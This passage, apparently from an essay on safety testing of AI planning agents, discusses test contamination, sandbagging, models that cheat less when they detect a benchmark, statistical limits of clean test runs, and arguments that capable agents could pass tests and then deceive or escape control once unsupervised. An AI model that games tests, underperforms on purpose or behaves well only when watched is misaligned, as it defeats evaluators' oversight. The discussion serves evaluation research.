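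The game Diplomacy would suit a test of search among people, because opponents respond to the player's plans, alliances change halfway through a game, and researchers could strengthen or weaken the separate planning component of a program such as Cicero. But Diplomacy has exact rules and a final score, so it covers only the side of the comparison that has a checker. Lying is also a normal part of play, so a broken promise in the game is weak evidence of how the same system would treat a supplier.

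### Familiar tests, harnesses and weak effort

Claude Fable 5.2 had information about Vending-Bench before the test. According to 新智元, the model reproduced a detail from the original paper, that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base sales figure. The simulation uses these three numbers to calculate customer demand. If a drink sells ten a day at a reference price of $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5, raising the price by 20% cuts sales by about 30%, to seven. An agent with this information could calculate good prices with a little algebra, but that skill would be much less useful with real customers.

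In this case the knowledge doesn't seem to have helped. Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. It placed small orders, missed bulk discounts and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. But a stronger result from a contaminated model would be hard to interpret, so evaluators need new simulations with unpublished rules, and they need to change those rules from time to time.

Results also depend on the harness. Chen and colleagues report that the same model can complete longer tasks in a better harness, and they consider it an open question how much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from the harness. Evaluators trying to predict danger should test the best available harness, because people will use it. If they want to measure what search contributes, they have to keep everything else the same. Removing a search program together with its memory of earlier attempts,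 for example, would not show how much each contributed.

An agent may also do less than it could. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, and weak elicitation makes test results too low. Head Topics' *Claude 5.2の計算回避行動* describes an example found by Goodhart Labs, a group that builds cheating tests. Fable 5.2 had to solve hard sums in its head, but the tool for entering answers could also serve as a calculator. The model rarely used it to cheat, but it stopped within three minutes in 12 of 17 runs with the tool and 6 of 19 without it. With so few runs, a gap that large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. Goodhart Labs interpreted the behavior as saving effort rather than deliberate concealment, but either would make the model look less capable than it was.

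Evaluators can reduce the problem by trying several harnesses, allowing more time and training the model on similar tasks. Failing to find an ability is still weaker evidence than finding it, because another prompt might elicit it.

### Models that recognise tests

Throughout its year running the benchmark's vending machine, Fable 5.2 treated events as part of a test. 新智元 reports that it took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It was partly right, since the benchmark's description lists both as possible events. Andon Labs thought the model's reluctance to take risks explained only part of its poor result. Even so, a model that treats events this way is poorly suited to a test in which the world changes halfway through.

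Models now commonly show awareness that they are being tested. Anthropic examined automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a closely related model, with tools that read its internal state. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts a judge connected signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 32% for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not say how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. If suspecting a test made the model more careful, it could behave worse in use than the audits suggest.

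peralice (2026) measured this effect in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* by placing models in an environment with a tempting shortcut, then adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the added line may have acted partly as a hint to behave. On a different task with an exploitable flaw, Fable 5.2 cheated anyway.

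The experiment is still a good model for the incentive test. An evaluator could test the planner at every level of search, with and without such a cue. If extra search widened the gap in misbehaviour between the two conditions, the planner would be using its search to behave well when watched, which would be more worrying than a steady rate of misbehaviour.

### What 3,000 clean runs can show

Suppose an agent never resists a handover in 3,000 runs. If the runs are independent and the true rate of resistance is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately the same limit. If a company then used the agent a million times, up to about 1,000 incidents would still be consistent with the test.

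The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Three thousand runs across ten scenarios provide little evidence about an eleventh, and if the grader notices only half the incidents, the bound doubles. Test awareness weakens it further. If the model recognised the test in nine runs out of ten and behaved safely in all of those, only the other 300 runs would show how it acts when it thinks a situation is real, and the bound for such situations would be 1 in 100.

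Long tasks make large samples expensive. Andon Labs puts the cost of one year of Vending-Bench 2 at $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so 3,000 runs would cost about $312,000 or $2.4 million. Its September comparison used six single-player runs per model. An event that never occurs in six runs could still have a true rate of 39%. This isn't a flaw in a benchmark designed to measure profit, but Astra's clean record in a handful of games doesn't show that it would rarely lie.

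### Whether testing can reveal the danger

Cohen and colleagues make a stronger claim than these statistical points. They argue that testing is unlikely to uncover the tendency of sufficiently capable long-term planning agents to deceive people and escape their control. They base their proposed ban on this argument.

Osogami presents the reasoning as a dilemma. An agent tested in the real world has a real opportunity to do irreversible harm. A test in an artificial world is safe, but a capable agent may recognise it and behave well until the opportunity is real. It might also behave well until a fixed date, when it would already be in use, or cause harm only when nobody is supervising it. A planner that expects more reward after deployment has a reason to pass the test, and the better it plans, the better it should be at passing. Running more tests doesn't help, because they still only show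 how the agent behaves when tested.

One answer is that the claim covers only agents capable enough to hide their harmful tendencies. If these tendencies grow with search, they should appear first in systems that can't conceal them, and evaluators could stop there. Fable 5.1 cheated openly and often, which fits this hope. But the next version changed its behaviour when told it was in a benchmark, which suggests that the period of visible misbehaviour may be short. Developers may also shorten it by training away whatever the tests catch.

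Evaluators can examine the inside of a system as well as its behaviour. This is easier with the Q* recipe because they can run its value function on any state. They could score the same plan with the supervisor watching and with the supervisor away. If unauthorised access scores badly only when the supervisor is watching, the planner has an incentive to wait until the supervisor is away. Evaluators could detect this incentive before the agent misbehaves. The check works less well if the planning is internal, or if the value function has also learned to recognise artificial situations.

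A third approach does not depend on the agent's honesty. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues proposed assuming that a model may be trying to cause harm and testing whether the safeguards would stop it. A team of people plays the hostile model and tries to get past the monitors. This tests the safeguards, so a model can't spoil the result by behaving well during testing. But the result's reliability depends on the team's skill, and Cohen and colleagues are concerned with agents that plan far more effectively than people.

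The claim is too pessimistic about current systems, since tests have repeatedly found deception, cheating and resistance to shutdown. But it seems largely right about behavioural tests of an agent that could outplan everyone testing it. Passing those tests would be little evidence that the agent was safe, and inspection of its internals would have to become much more reliable to provide that evidence.

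Regulators would still need a way to recognise such an agent. Cohen and colleagues propose treating a system as dangerously capable if developers trained it with enough resources to make dangerous abilities possible. This test doesn't rely on the system's behaviour. Osogami objects that training resources are a poor guide when much of an agent's ability comes from computation during use. A modest model running a very large search could stay under a limit on training resources.
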